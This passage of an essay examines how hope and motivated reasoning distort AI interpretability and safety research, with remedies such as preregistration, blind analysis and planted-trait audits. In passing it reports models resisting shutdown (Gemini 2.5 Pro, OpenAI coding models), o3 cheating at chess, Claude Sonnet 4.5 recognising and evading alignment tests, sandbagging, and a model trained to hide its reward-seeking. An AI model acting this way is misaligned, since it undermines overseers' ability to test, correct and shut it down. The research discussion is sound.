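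No published study appears to have tested AI researchers in any of these ways. The closest recent experiment tested AI agents. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents 20,000 invented medical records and asked whether an exposure caused a type of throat cancer. The numbers stayed the same whether the files called the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or X. The agents concluded that the exposure was harmful most often when it was called alcohol, which they had already considered a likely cause, and least often when it was called vaccination.

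Different priors could produce different conclusions from the same records, so Yang also examined how the agents worked. Some ran more analyses or chose different ones depending on the label, which Yang treats as suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. But Yang defines the motive as protecting a prior belief, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wanting a particular result. A version for people could give researchers identical numbers labelled as results from their own method or from a rival's, but it would need one of the designs above to rule out honest differences in prior belief as the explanation.

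Without such a study, the best evidence comes from researchers who said what they wanted. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the lead researchers of the Kantamneni study, admits that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" It describes how promising results misled them several times, then faded when they found a stronger baseline. In one experiment, letting SAE probes use every word of a text raised the share of comparisons they won from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. When the researchers let an ordinary probe use every word too, the share fell to 8.7 per cent. In another, the SAE's advantage came from picking the best score on the test data, and disappeared when they chose the method on separate data.

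Each of these temporary errors favoured the result the researchers wanted. But a weak baseline makes any new method look better, so the errors might have happened even if the researchers had not hoped for that result. They also kept looking for better baselines, and Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, suggested one of the checks. Despite their hope, they reached and published a negative conclusion.

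### Motives for pessimism

People can also have motives for expecting AI to go badly. A former cognitive bias researcher who now works on AI alignment points out that motivated reasoning could come from looking forward to a bright future, but also from attachment to a theory, membership of a group, or an identity as someone farsighted enough to face doom. A person who has warned of a danger for years may fear it and still dislike evidence that the warning was wrong. A comment on the essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that motives have the most influence on questions that are difficult to resolve, because they can tip the balance between competing answers. Many questions about AI risk are difficult to resolve, so motives could bias the answers towards optimism or pessimism.

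Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, raise this concern about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and take the risk seriously, but they argue that worried researchers may be prone to read too much into behaviour that looks sinister, especially in a small, close community with shared expectations.

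They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers were hopeful rather than afraid. The psychologist Herb Terrace had imagined taking his chimpanzee, Nim, to the African jungle as an interpreter. But when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Earlier researchers had collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

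Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in the research on scheming. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This showed that models can hide what they know, but they may simply have been following instructions. In another, models played chess against a strong program, and the researchers defined cheating to include unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, compared with 8 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

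They also suggest a control for experiments in which a model must choose between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down. Researchers could give it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as much, its behaviour in the shutdown experiment would be weaker evidence that it wanted to survive.

Missing controls don't show that fear caused these errors, or that hope caused the errors in the other cases. Summerfield and colleagues did not measure what anyone wanted, and researchers who honestly thought scheming was likely could have made the same mistakes. The criticism by Summerfield and colleagues also covers only work published by mid-2025, so it can't settle what later experiments show about newer models.

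High stakes, like hope, can justify acting on a possibility that seems unlikely, but they don't justify a higher credence in it. A developer might reasonably restrict a model that it thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being a schemer, but would still be wrong to call the model a schemer.

### Negative results that people overread

Some readers concluded from the negative findings about SAEs that the whole method had failed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that the main failures came from tasks in which researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has specified, such as what makes people click on a headline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* had said that its findings could not rule out benefits on other tasks.

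The distinction is sensible, since an ordinary probe starts with an advantage when someone can label the concept. But Peng and colleagues made it after seeing which experiments had succeeded, and Movva led the work behind one of their two main successes. They have as much reason as anyone to prefer an explanation that rescues the method. New comparisons on discovery tasks would test the distinction better than sorting the old results.

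The comparison in the Kantamneni study may also have been slightly unfair to SAE probes. A commenter on the researchers' post noted that they used the same layer of the model for every task. If a concept was clear only at another layer, an ordinary probe could still combine many weak clues, while an SAE probe limited to a few features could not. Someone who replied accepted the point in principle but doubted it would make much difference.

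The 2018 tests of saliency maps had a similar problem. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods tested fully passed, so a reader might discard the others. But on the images with several objects in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, simple gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

### How strongly hope can be named as a cause

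Hope is a more plausible cause in the SAE case than in the others. Researchers at DeepMind and in the Kantamneni study said they had wanted or hoped for success, and researchers in the field were slow to make easy comparisons that could have had disappointing results. Hope probably helped to attract the investment. It is less certain that hope also distorted anyone's reading of the results, because the early enthusiasm could have come from an honest belief that readable features were real concepts.

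Hope plausibly helped lead researchers to read too much into saliency maps, contrast-consistent search and causal tracing. In all three cases, they favoured the welcome explanation of an ambiguous result. But a convincing picture or a successful edit would also persuade someone with no stake in the method, and nobody measured what these researchers wanted separately from what they expected.

The evidence that hope distorted the assessment is weaker for weak-to-strong generalization and the AI agents. Commercial interest and the ordinary pressure to simplify explain the boldest announcements at least as well as hope does, and the researchers themselves reported the main reasons for doubt. Choosing the highest of many scores would have inflated the agents' results even if nobody had hoped for success.

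There is little reason to invoke hope in the study of AI assistants, because the joint score could not distinguish oversight from deference. In the case of debate, one of the original researchers helped find and report a serious flaw. Hope may still affect which debate experiments a reader believes.

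## Fixing the test before the result is known

Researchers can guard against reading too much into results without first knowing how far hope is to blame. If they decide in advance what to measure and what will count as success, hope, money, haste and the wish to publish have less room to affect their conclusions. Researchers in medicine, psychology and physics have used some of these practices for years, while others are newer and suit AI research. The evidence that they work is uneven.

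### Preregistration and registered reports

A researcher who preregisters a study files a dated copy of her hypothesis, main measure and planned analysis before she has the data. She can still change any of these later, but readers can see that she did. In a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 96 per cent of the standard papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

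The figure of 96 per cent is suspiciously high. A study with the customary 80 per cent power would confirm a true hypothesis only 80 per cent of the time, and Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, points out that psychology is notorious for low power. If standard studies really succeed 44 per cent of the time, researchers and journals would have to leave out about 97 per cent of the failures to reach 96 per cent by omission alone. More probably, some researchers also turned failures into successes, for instance by trying several analyses or rewriting the hypothesis to fit the result.

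However, these studies were not randomly assigned to a format. Psychologists may prefer registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, such as when repeating a surprising experiment. That could explain much of the gap, but it can't easily explain the 96 per cent, which would require nearly every hypothesis to be true and the studies to have far more statistical power than usual.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared heart disease trials from before and after registration became standard in medicine. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by one American institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8 per cent) did. Investigators had registered all the later trials before publication, but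 none of the earlier ones.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half the trials could have reported a success, not far below the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop and don't claim that registration caused it. About 60 per cent of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the comparisons had not become tougher. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for new treatments to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so these data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Twelve of the later trials had received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry,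 so their investigators must have registered them after work had begun.

Preregistration also can't fix a badly designed test. A team could have registered a plan to count how many saliency maps outlined the right object, followed it exactly, and still not discovered that a network with random weights produced much the same maps.

### Hiding the answer from the analyst

A fixed plan can break down when the data contain something nobody expected, such as readings from a faulty sensor. In blind analysis, a computer alters the data so that researchers cannot see their result until they have mostly finished the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). This lets them adapt the plan without steering towards the answer they want. Blinded outcome assessment is a different method.

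Physicists can settle their method before they know the result by having a computer shift the answer by a secret amount. Suppose the data give a value of 3.2 and the computer subtracts 1.7, so the physicists see 1.5. They find a faulty sensor and remove its readings, and the figure rises to 1.9. They can see that the correction adds 0.4, but not whether it brings the answer closer to the one they hoped for, so they have to judge the correction on its merits. Once they have settled all such choices, the computer reveals the 1.7, and they add it back and report 3.6. Physicists can also hide the part of the data where an effect would appear and develop their method on the rest.

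A researcher who doesn't know which results are disappointing can't look for faults only in those, which prevents the selective checking that can inflate her credence. The same safeguard works against other motives. Inside Higher Ed quotes its proposers on several, including the desires to refute competitors and to be first.

Analysts can often choose between several ways to analyze the same data. When Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 teams the same data on whether football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. Someone who wanted either answer could have found a defensible analysis that gave it.

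MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a physicist, want other sciences to adopt blind analysis, which is already common in parts of physics. They acknowledge that it can be hard to hide the answer without destroying features of the data researchers need, and that researchers may be reluctant to adopt a method that might deny them a desirable result. They also say researchers should test how well such methods work, so the case for blind analysis still rests more on its logic than on measured benefits.

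*Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blind analysis to psychologists and notes that it takes at least two people, one to alter the data and one to analyse them. An AI team could do this easily by having a colleague replace the names of the methods with letters before passing on the scores, although that would fail if the analyst could guess which method was which.

### Writing down forecasts

Before seeing a result, each researcher can also write down how likely she thinks the study is to succeed. A single forecast reveals very little, because even if her forecasts are accurate, three in ten experiments she gives a 70 per cent chance should fail. But if she gives 20 independent experiments a 70 per cent chance each and only nine succeed, she is probably too optimistic, because accurate forecasts would lead to nine or fewer successes less than 2 per cent of the time.

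Forecasts exposed such a habit among the lead investigators of clinical trials. Without a written record, they could easily have remembered expecting less.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a researcher thinks an experiment has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. If she says so, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she says 70 per cent to encourage her colleagues, it rises to 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.7 × 0.7², or 0.37.

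It also helps to start a forecast from how often similar studies have succeeded. According to *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large medical trials significantly favoured the treatment on their main outcome, and their results tended to be less favourable than those of earlier, smaller trials. An investigator who gives such a trial a 70 per cent chance of success should be able to explain why she expects it to do better than most.

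Forecasts reveal optimism better than they reduce it. Training made the cancer experts only slightly more accurate, but colleagues can adjust for a researcher's known optimism. If her 70 per cent forecasts come true 45 per cent of the time, they can treat her next 70 per cent forecast as closer to 45 per cent.

### Google DeepMind's rules

Preregistration works best when researchers already have a clear question, and much AI research starts without one. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, sets out rules for this kind of work. The team behind it had cut back its research on SAEs after a linear probe did better at detecting harmful prompts.

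The team's main rule is to measure progress on a "proxy task", an objective test that stands in for a larger goal and can be run on today's models. The task should matter even to someone with no interest in the method. To check this, researchers ask whether success would make them more confident that they were getting closer to the goal. The team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct a model's activity more accurately, but could not say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. The team now thinks it would have made much faster progress with proxy tasks.

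Google DeepMind illustrates the rule with a problem at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become good at recognising them as tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activity, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better. The DeepMind researchers admit that a year earlier they would have predicted that SAEs would help. They also note that the direction itself might have contained something that encouraged misbehaviour, though they think this unlikely.

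Another rule is to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. The team followed it when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Judging by its written reasoning, the model seemed confused because it could not both finish its mathematics problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they investigated no further. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model. Starting with simple methods gives researchers a baseline before they spend months on something more elaborate. The DeepMind team says that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are biased towards "fancy" techniques.

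The team also limits open-ended exploration, usually to two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a task on which their idea makes a difference, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. If they don't find one, they can extend the work only once, with a new time limit.

The evidence for these rules is mostly the Google DeepMind team's own experience, in examples the team chose itself. Nobody has compared groups that follow the rules with similar groups that don't. Lindsey's team is a partial counterexample, since it explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Google DeepMind team attributes the success of Lindsey's team to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

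### When the task becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a test yet miss every strategic lie. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their task could differ from their goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the rules but objects that this advice includes no method for detecting when a task no longer matches the goal.

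In Anthropic's August study, a method that agents developed on one benchmark failed on other tests of the same problem. This suggests a partial answer. A team could reserve a second task that measures the same goal differently, and check it rarely. If scores rise on the main task but not on the second, the main task has probably become a poor guide. This check could still fail if both tasks share a fault.

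*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that scores will crowd out understanding, because a researcher can improve a score without learning how a model works, or learn how it works without beating a simple method. The DeepMind team answers that a task can test understanding directly. For example, researchers who think they know why a model deceives people can predict the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception.

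### Ideas that need years

Early tests could also end work on good ideas that mature slowly. One reader of DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for, especially before they had invented them.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the older aim of understanding neural networks completely. He agrees that researchers need feedback, but thinks ambitious work can supply its own. For instance, they can identify the circuit (the set of internal parts) they believe produces a behaviour, disable everything else and check whether the model still behaves the same way. In 2022, a circuit for one simple behaviour included more than two dozen large components. Gao's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller ones, though it did so by training new models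 that were easier to interpret. He also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures.

A recent dispute gives some support to the worry about slow ideas. SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that most neurons in large language models have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* calls this a meaningful contribution but says that some of the excitement was excessive, and that the apparent jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent of neurons being interpretable was not a like-for-like comparison. If the finding holds up, researchers may have given up on individual neurons too early.

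Google DeepMind replies that some researchers should pursue such ideas, and that two weeks is a point to decide deliberately whether to continue. It thinks the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, though it finds this hard to measure.

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed early test should count. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 10 per cent chance of eventually working, and that ideas that eventually work pass a two-week test only 20 per cent of the time, while the rest pass 5 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, so her estimate should fall only to about 9 per cent. If success would be worth 40 times the cost, the idea is still worth pursuing unless she has a better one. The same failure would be a strong reason to stop if ideas that eventually work nearly always passed. Researchers therefore need to estimate, before the test,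 how often a good but immature idea would fail it.

### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers seldom know the true explanation of a model's behaviour, which makes an attractive explanation hard to refute. One team can get round this by training a model to have a hidden trait and asking others, who don't know the trait, to find it. An investigator then has to name the right trait to succeed, however much she wants her tool to work. In 2025 Marks and colleagues did this with a model trained to seek high scores from its reward model and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of investigators succeeded.

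Google DeepMind points out that the investigators' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. This was a weakness of the test because a team investigating a real model might not have such documents.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the idea to 56 models with 14 traits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which could repeat the test many times and make ten guesses in each run. Using ordinary conversation, the agent found the trait in 35.5 per cent of runs. It found the trait in 58.0 per cent when given a tool that used another model to write many openings for the target to continue. SAEs helped very little overall.

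One result shows why such tests still need baselines. For models trained in one way to oppose AI regulation, adding an SAE raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

A high score can also reflect how the organisers planted the trait. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes training 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any conversation about the military. The researchers used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well interpretability tools found the quirks still varied greatly with the training method, and quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into a model's normal training.

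*Pando* (2026) argues that failures on planted answers are still informative, because a tool that cannot recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to work on a real model. Successes are harder to interpret. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps investigators find planted traits would help as much with behaviour that arises naturally.

### A plan for an oversight experiment

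A team could combine several of these practices in a one-page plan. In this invented example, the team wants to know whether an AI critic helps people review computer programs.

| Item | Decision before the experiment |
|---|---|
| Claim | With a critic's comments, reviewers tell sound programs from faulty ones better than they or the critic could alone |
| Materials | 500 sound programs and 500 with a planted fault; only an organiser outside the team has the key |
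| Baselines | Reviewers working alone; copying the critic's verdict every time |
| Control | Comments of the same length and tone that point to random lines |
| Metric | Youden's J, the share of sound programs that reviewers accept minus the share of faulty ones they accept |
| Threshold | J at least 0.10 higher than with either baseline or the control |
| Analysis | The team decides which reviews to exclude before it sees the key, and runs the test once |
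| Starting credence | 30 per cent |

Comparing the reviewers with a baseline that copies the critic shows whether they add anything to its judgement. The control shows whether the comments help because they are accurate or just because they make people read more carefully. If the verdicts are independent, then with this many programs the critic's comments would come out 0.10 ahead of an equally good alternative by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

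The team also writes down how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

| Result | If true | If false | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the threshold in all three comparisons | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Beats reviewers working alone, but fails at least one other comparison | 12% | 40% | 11% |
| Does not beat reviewers working alone | 8% | 50% | 6% |

The team allows for a 10 per cent chance of a false success, well above the chance of one arising by luck alone. The planted faults might be unusually easy for the critic to find, or the experiment might have an unnoticed flaw.

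The middle result should lower the team's credence in the claim from 30 to 11 per cent, because it is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. A hopeful team would be most likely to read too much into this result. It could truthfully report that reviewers did better with the critic's comments than without them, and readers would probably find that encouraging. None of the results would show whether reviewers could cope with a critic that was trying to mislead them.

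The percentages are guesses, and hope can affect them too, so the team should ask a sceptic for her own figures before it starts. If she thinks the critic would meet the threshold 30 per cent of the time even if the claim were false, a success should raise the team's credence only to 53 per cent. The team can then ask what flaw she has in mind and add a control for it while it can still change the experiment.

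## Keeping hope apart from judgement

A plan like this still relies on people to give honest percentages, and the people who know most about a method often hope it will succeed. Several writers have proposed ways for one person to keep that hope without letting it raise her estimate of the method's chances. A research group can also divide the work, so that some members pursue an unlikely idea while others judge the results.

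### Acting on a hope without believing it

Pettit (2004), in *Hope and Its Place in Mind*, compares hope to the caution of someone renovating a house. The builder quotes $100,000, but the owner plans as if the bill will be $110,000. She need not believe the higher figure. She can put her actual belief "offline" while she makes decisions. People who hope, in Pettit's fuller sense of the word, similarly set aside their actual estimate, which might make them lose heart, and act as if the outcome had a good chance. Many people find a 10 per cent chance so depressing that they try less hard and reduce it further. Hope lets them "give success the 10 percent chance it really has", and keeps their effort steady when the evidence fluctuates.

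Pettit denies that hoping in this way is self-deception, since a hopeful person can openly admit what she is doing. But he allows that she may ask not to hear the evidence in case it destroys her hope. That may do a patient little harm, but a researcher's job is to produce and judge the evidence. Her hope would therefore be most likely to affect her judgement by leading her to avoid unfavourable results. A colleague could check by asking her for the strongest result against her method, or by reading her past forecasts. If her confidence has not changed after several clearly unfavourable results, she is probably ignoring them.

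Acting as if success were likely can lead a researcher to choose the wrong project, just as an inflated credence can. She should choose between projects using her real credences, and use the hopeful assumption only to decide how hard to work.

Will Fleisher allows researchers to go further and publicly defend a theory they think is probably false. In *Rational Endorsement*, he describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured Madagascan moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and she thinks they are probably right. But few people are investigating the theory that the moths use the colours to signal to one another, so she takes it up, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

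Fleisher calls the researcher's attitude endorsement. She can endorse a theory for reasons other than evidence that it is true, such as its being easy to test or neglected by others. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, he adds that her own preference for a theory can be a good reason to endorse it, because she will be more motivated to develop it. Letting the same preference change her beliefs would be motivated reasoning. When she bets, builds something or advises a government, she should go by how likely she thinks the theory is to be true.

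This requires Ellie's audience to know which kind of statement she is making. Fleisher distinguishes reports of evidence, which listeners are meant to believe, from advocacy, which is meant to start a debate. He concedes that people can confuse the two, especially when a claim reaches an audience the speaker didn't intend. Ellie could check for this confusion by asking her readers what probability they think she gives the theory. If they say 80 per cent and she would say 30, they have mistaken her advocacy for a report of evidence.

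Endorsing the theory could also distort how Ellie reads her own data, because endorsers use the theory as a premise in further reasoning. If she watches a video of two moths meeting and assumes that moths signal to one another, she will probably see signals, and she can't count the video as support for the theory. Someone who doesn't know the hypothesis could classify the same videos, and a large difference between their classifications and hers would reveal the distortion.

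### Useful false beliefs

Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended a riskier approach in *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014). He deliberately cultivated false beliefs that made him more productive, and tried to keep them in separate mental compartments. For example, he thought it fairly probable that he could eventually understand any idea another person had understood, but while studying he treated this as certain. He had also convinced his intuitions that dangerous AI would arrive within about 15 years, although his considered view was that it could take decades. (That belief was frightening rather than hopeful, but he adopted it for the same reason.)

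Soares advised readers to check such beliefs regularly against their real ones and to keep them from affecting the rest of their thinking. He also acknowledged that people fall back on intuition whenever they aren't paying attention. Researchers make many small decisions that way, such as whether an odd result is worth checking again. When a reader asked how to compartmentalize a belief, he recommended ignoring all the evidence against it and letting successes strengthen it but not letting failures weaken it. A researcher who treated her experiments this way would make the same mistake as one who reports only the tests her method passes.

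A researcher could record which results she rechecks, to see whether they are mostly the disappointing ones. She could also write down a quick forecast and a considered one for each experiment. If the considered forecasts drift towards the quick ones without new evidence, the false belief has probably spread to her considered judgement.

One reader who tried the approach reported burnout and difficulty taking in new evidence while intuitively convinced of something. This is a single case, but Soares has since disowned the essay. A note at the top now says that people can get all the benefits without making their beliefs less accurate.

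### One convenient assumption after another

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, warned against a related habit among people who, like him, thought humanity had almost no chance of making advanced AI safe. Some of them reason that if a certain assumption is false, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is true. The argument has some appeal because a plan can help only if its assumptions hold.

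Yudkowsky objected that people rarely stop at one assumption. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they assume that away too, and soon they are planning for a world that is extremely unlikely to exist. He also thought that if good luck came, it would probably take a form nobody had planned for, and would help only people who had kept working on the problem as it was. Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about a good deal, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he also warns against saying "well I might as well assume there's a hope".

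Each added assumption can sharply reduce a project's expected return. Suppose a project costs one unit, would be worth 40 if it succeeded, and depends on several independent assumptions, each 40 per cent likely to be true. With three assumptions, its chance of success is 6.4 per cent and its expected return is about 2.6 units. A fourth lowers the return to about 1 unit, and a fifth to 0.4, which is less than the project costs. Someone who adds the assumptions one at a time, months apart, may never notice this, but listing them all with their probabilities would reveal it.

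Yudkowsky's own advice could distort judgement in the opposite direction. He suggested that if a plan in an untested field seems 40 per cent likely to work, it has no chance in practice. People tend to overlook obstacles, so some discount is sensible, but no result can raise a probability of zero. A pessimist can guard against discounting too heavily by forecasting partial results and checking whether experiments she expected to fail keep succeeding.

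### Why a field may want stubborn members

A research field may benefit from people who persist with an idea that most of their colleagues reject. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did.

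Kitcher illustrates the general point with chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody tries the other. He supposes that n people working on method i have a chance of success of

pᵢ × (1 − e^(−kn))

where pᵢ is the most the method could achieve with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumes that only one of the methods can succeed. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on the first method is

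n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and the two methods have at most a 60 and a 30 per cent chance of success. The formula gives about 13 chemists for the first method and 7 for the second. Together they have a 59 per cent chance of success, compared with 52 per cent if all 20 use the first method. But if the second method's maximum chance were no more than about 8 per cent, nobody should work on it.

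The seven chemists don't need to believe in their method, and it doesn't matter if they join for fame. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, a forum summary of Kitcher's argument, explains that people who want credit may choose neglected ideas more often than people who care only about the truth, since pioneers get more recognition.

But Kitcher also assumes that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". Without this condition, the stubborn minority could do harm. The seven chemists have a 15 per cent chance of finding the right structure. If they always announce a structure, 85 per cent of such announcements will be wrong, and nobody will be able to tell which. Researchers using sparse autoencoders had a similar problem, because they had no list of a model's true concepts to compare with the features they found.

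Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, models scientists who gather evidence gradually by repeatedly choosing between options such as two treatments, one of which is better. Each scientist uses the treatment she currently thinks is better, then updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If the better treatment does poorly early on by chance, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman's historical example is the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers, which researchers neglected until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

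Zollman found that a group of scientists can keep both options in use for long enough if they hear less from one another or start with extreme beliefs. When both conditions hold, the disagreement never ends and the group fails to settle on the truth. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) argues that limiting communication helps only under some settings of the model and would be poor advice for real scientists.

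Even Zollman's stubborn scientists read the evidence correctly. Suppose one of them starts out 95 per cent confident in a treatment, and three independent results each favour its rival by 3:1. Her odds fall from 19:1 to 19:27, which leaves her about 41 per cent confident, and she switches. If she instead read each result as favouring the rival by only 1.2:1, she would still be about 92 per cent confident. Strong initial confidence gives a neglected idea a longer trial, but a scientist who also underrates the evidence against it may never give it up.

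A group doesn't need extreme beliefs to keep an unlikely idea under investigation, because it can ask someone to work on it. *The Mix Matters* allows for this in a model like Zollman's, with separate rules for what scientists believe and what they investigate. Fleisher also cites experiments in which groups that began by disagreeing and debated their differences reached better answers. In his example from palaeoanthropology, researchers disagreed about whether small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores belonged to a new species or to modern humans with a growth disorder. Each side looked for new evidence and re-examined assumptions the other had relied on.

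### Who should weigh the evidence?

Another team can provide an impartial judgement by repeating the experiment. Repetition is good at exposing luck and mistakes, as the failed repeats of mouse experiments in the cancer project suggest. It would have been less useful in most of the AI cases, where the measurements were sound. Another team could have repeated Meng and colleagues' edits successfully without learning whether causal tracing had found where the model stored each fact. Neel Nanda's early replication of Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders likewise confirmed the features but not their usefulness.

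Adversarial collaboration is better suited to disputes about what a result means. Researchers who disagree design a study or analysis together, and agree in advance what each possible result would show. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that everyday happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no such limit. Kahneman and Killingsworth then re-analysed Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people.

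The approach works less well when no available data can settle the question. For a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was about 0.1 per cent. The approach is better suited to a dispute over existing data, such as the one about immigration researchers' politics, where the two sides could have agreed beforehand on which versions of the analysis to count.

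Outside reviewers can identify comparisons that the original researchers missed. Recchia and colleagues did this for the study of AI assistants, and Hase and colleagues for causal tracing. But reviewers have preferences too, as the psychologists who rated the manuscripts about student activists probably did. Critics can also overstate their results, as Korznikov and colleagues did.

Reviewers have motives too, which is a reason to apply the same rules to them. They can write down forecasts, judge results without knowing which method produced them, and say beforehand what would change their minds. Choosing reviewers who want different answers also helps, because their biases are less likely to favor the same conclusion.

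The objection that outsiders know too little is harder to answer. A newcomer may not realise that a test was unfair to a method, or that a small improvement was difficult to achieve. But she doesn't need to understand a saliency map to see that a network with random weights produces the same picture as a trained one. The people who built the method can list the ways a useless version might pass the test, and outsiders can then decide whether the experiment ruled them out. When a judgement needs expertise, specialists from a rival project may be the best choice. Independence alone may not improve forecasts much, judging by the small study of neurologists.

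### Considering the opposite

A researcher can also test her reading of a result by imagining that it had gone the other way. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tried this in 1984 with supporters and opponents of capital punishment. Participants read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deterred murder and the other suggesting that it did not. Without special instructions, they found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and their opinions became more extreme.

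Telling participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible had no effect on their bias. Other participants were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This removed the bias, and their opinions did not become more extreme. In a second experiment, people chose interview questions to test whether someone had a particular personality. Again, drawing their attention to the opposite possibility made them more even-handed than telling them to be fair did.

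The participants may have wanted their side to be right, but they also believed that it was, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works on hope in particular. They were judging other people's research in a single session. Someone who has spent two years on their own research method may find it much harder to imagine the opposite result honestly.

A 2002 study of a related error, hindsight bias, suggests keeping the exercise short. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of other ways a historical conflict could have ended. People who had to list ten found it difficult and became more convinced that the real outcome had been predictable. The study did not replicate the 1984 experiment, but a researcher who struggles to list ten reasons why her method might fail could similarly conclude that it probably won't.

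### One claim in three sentences

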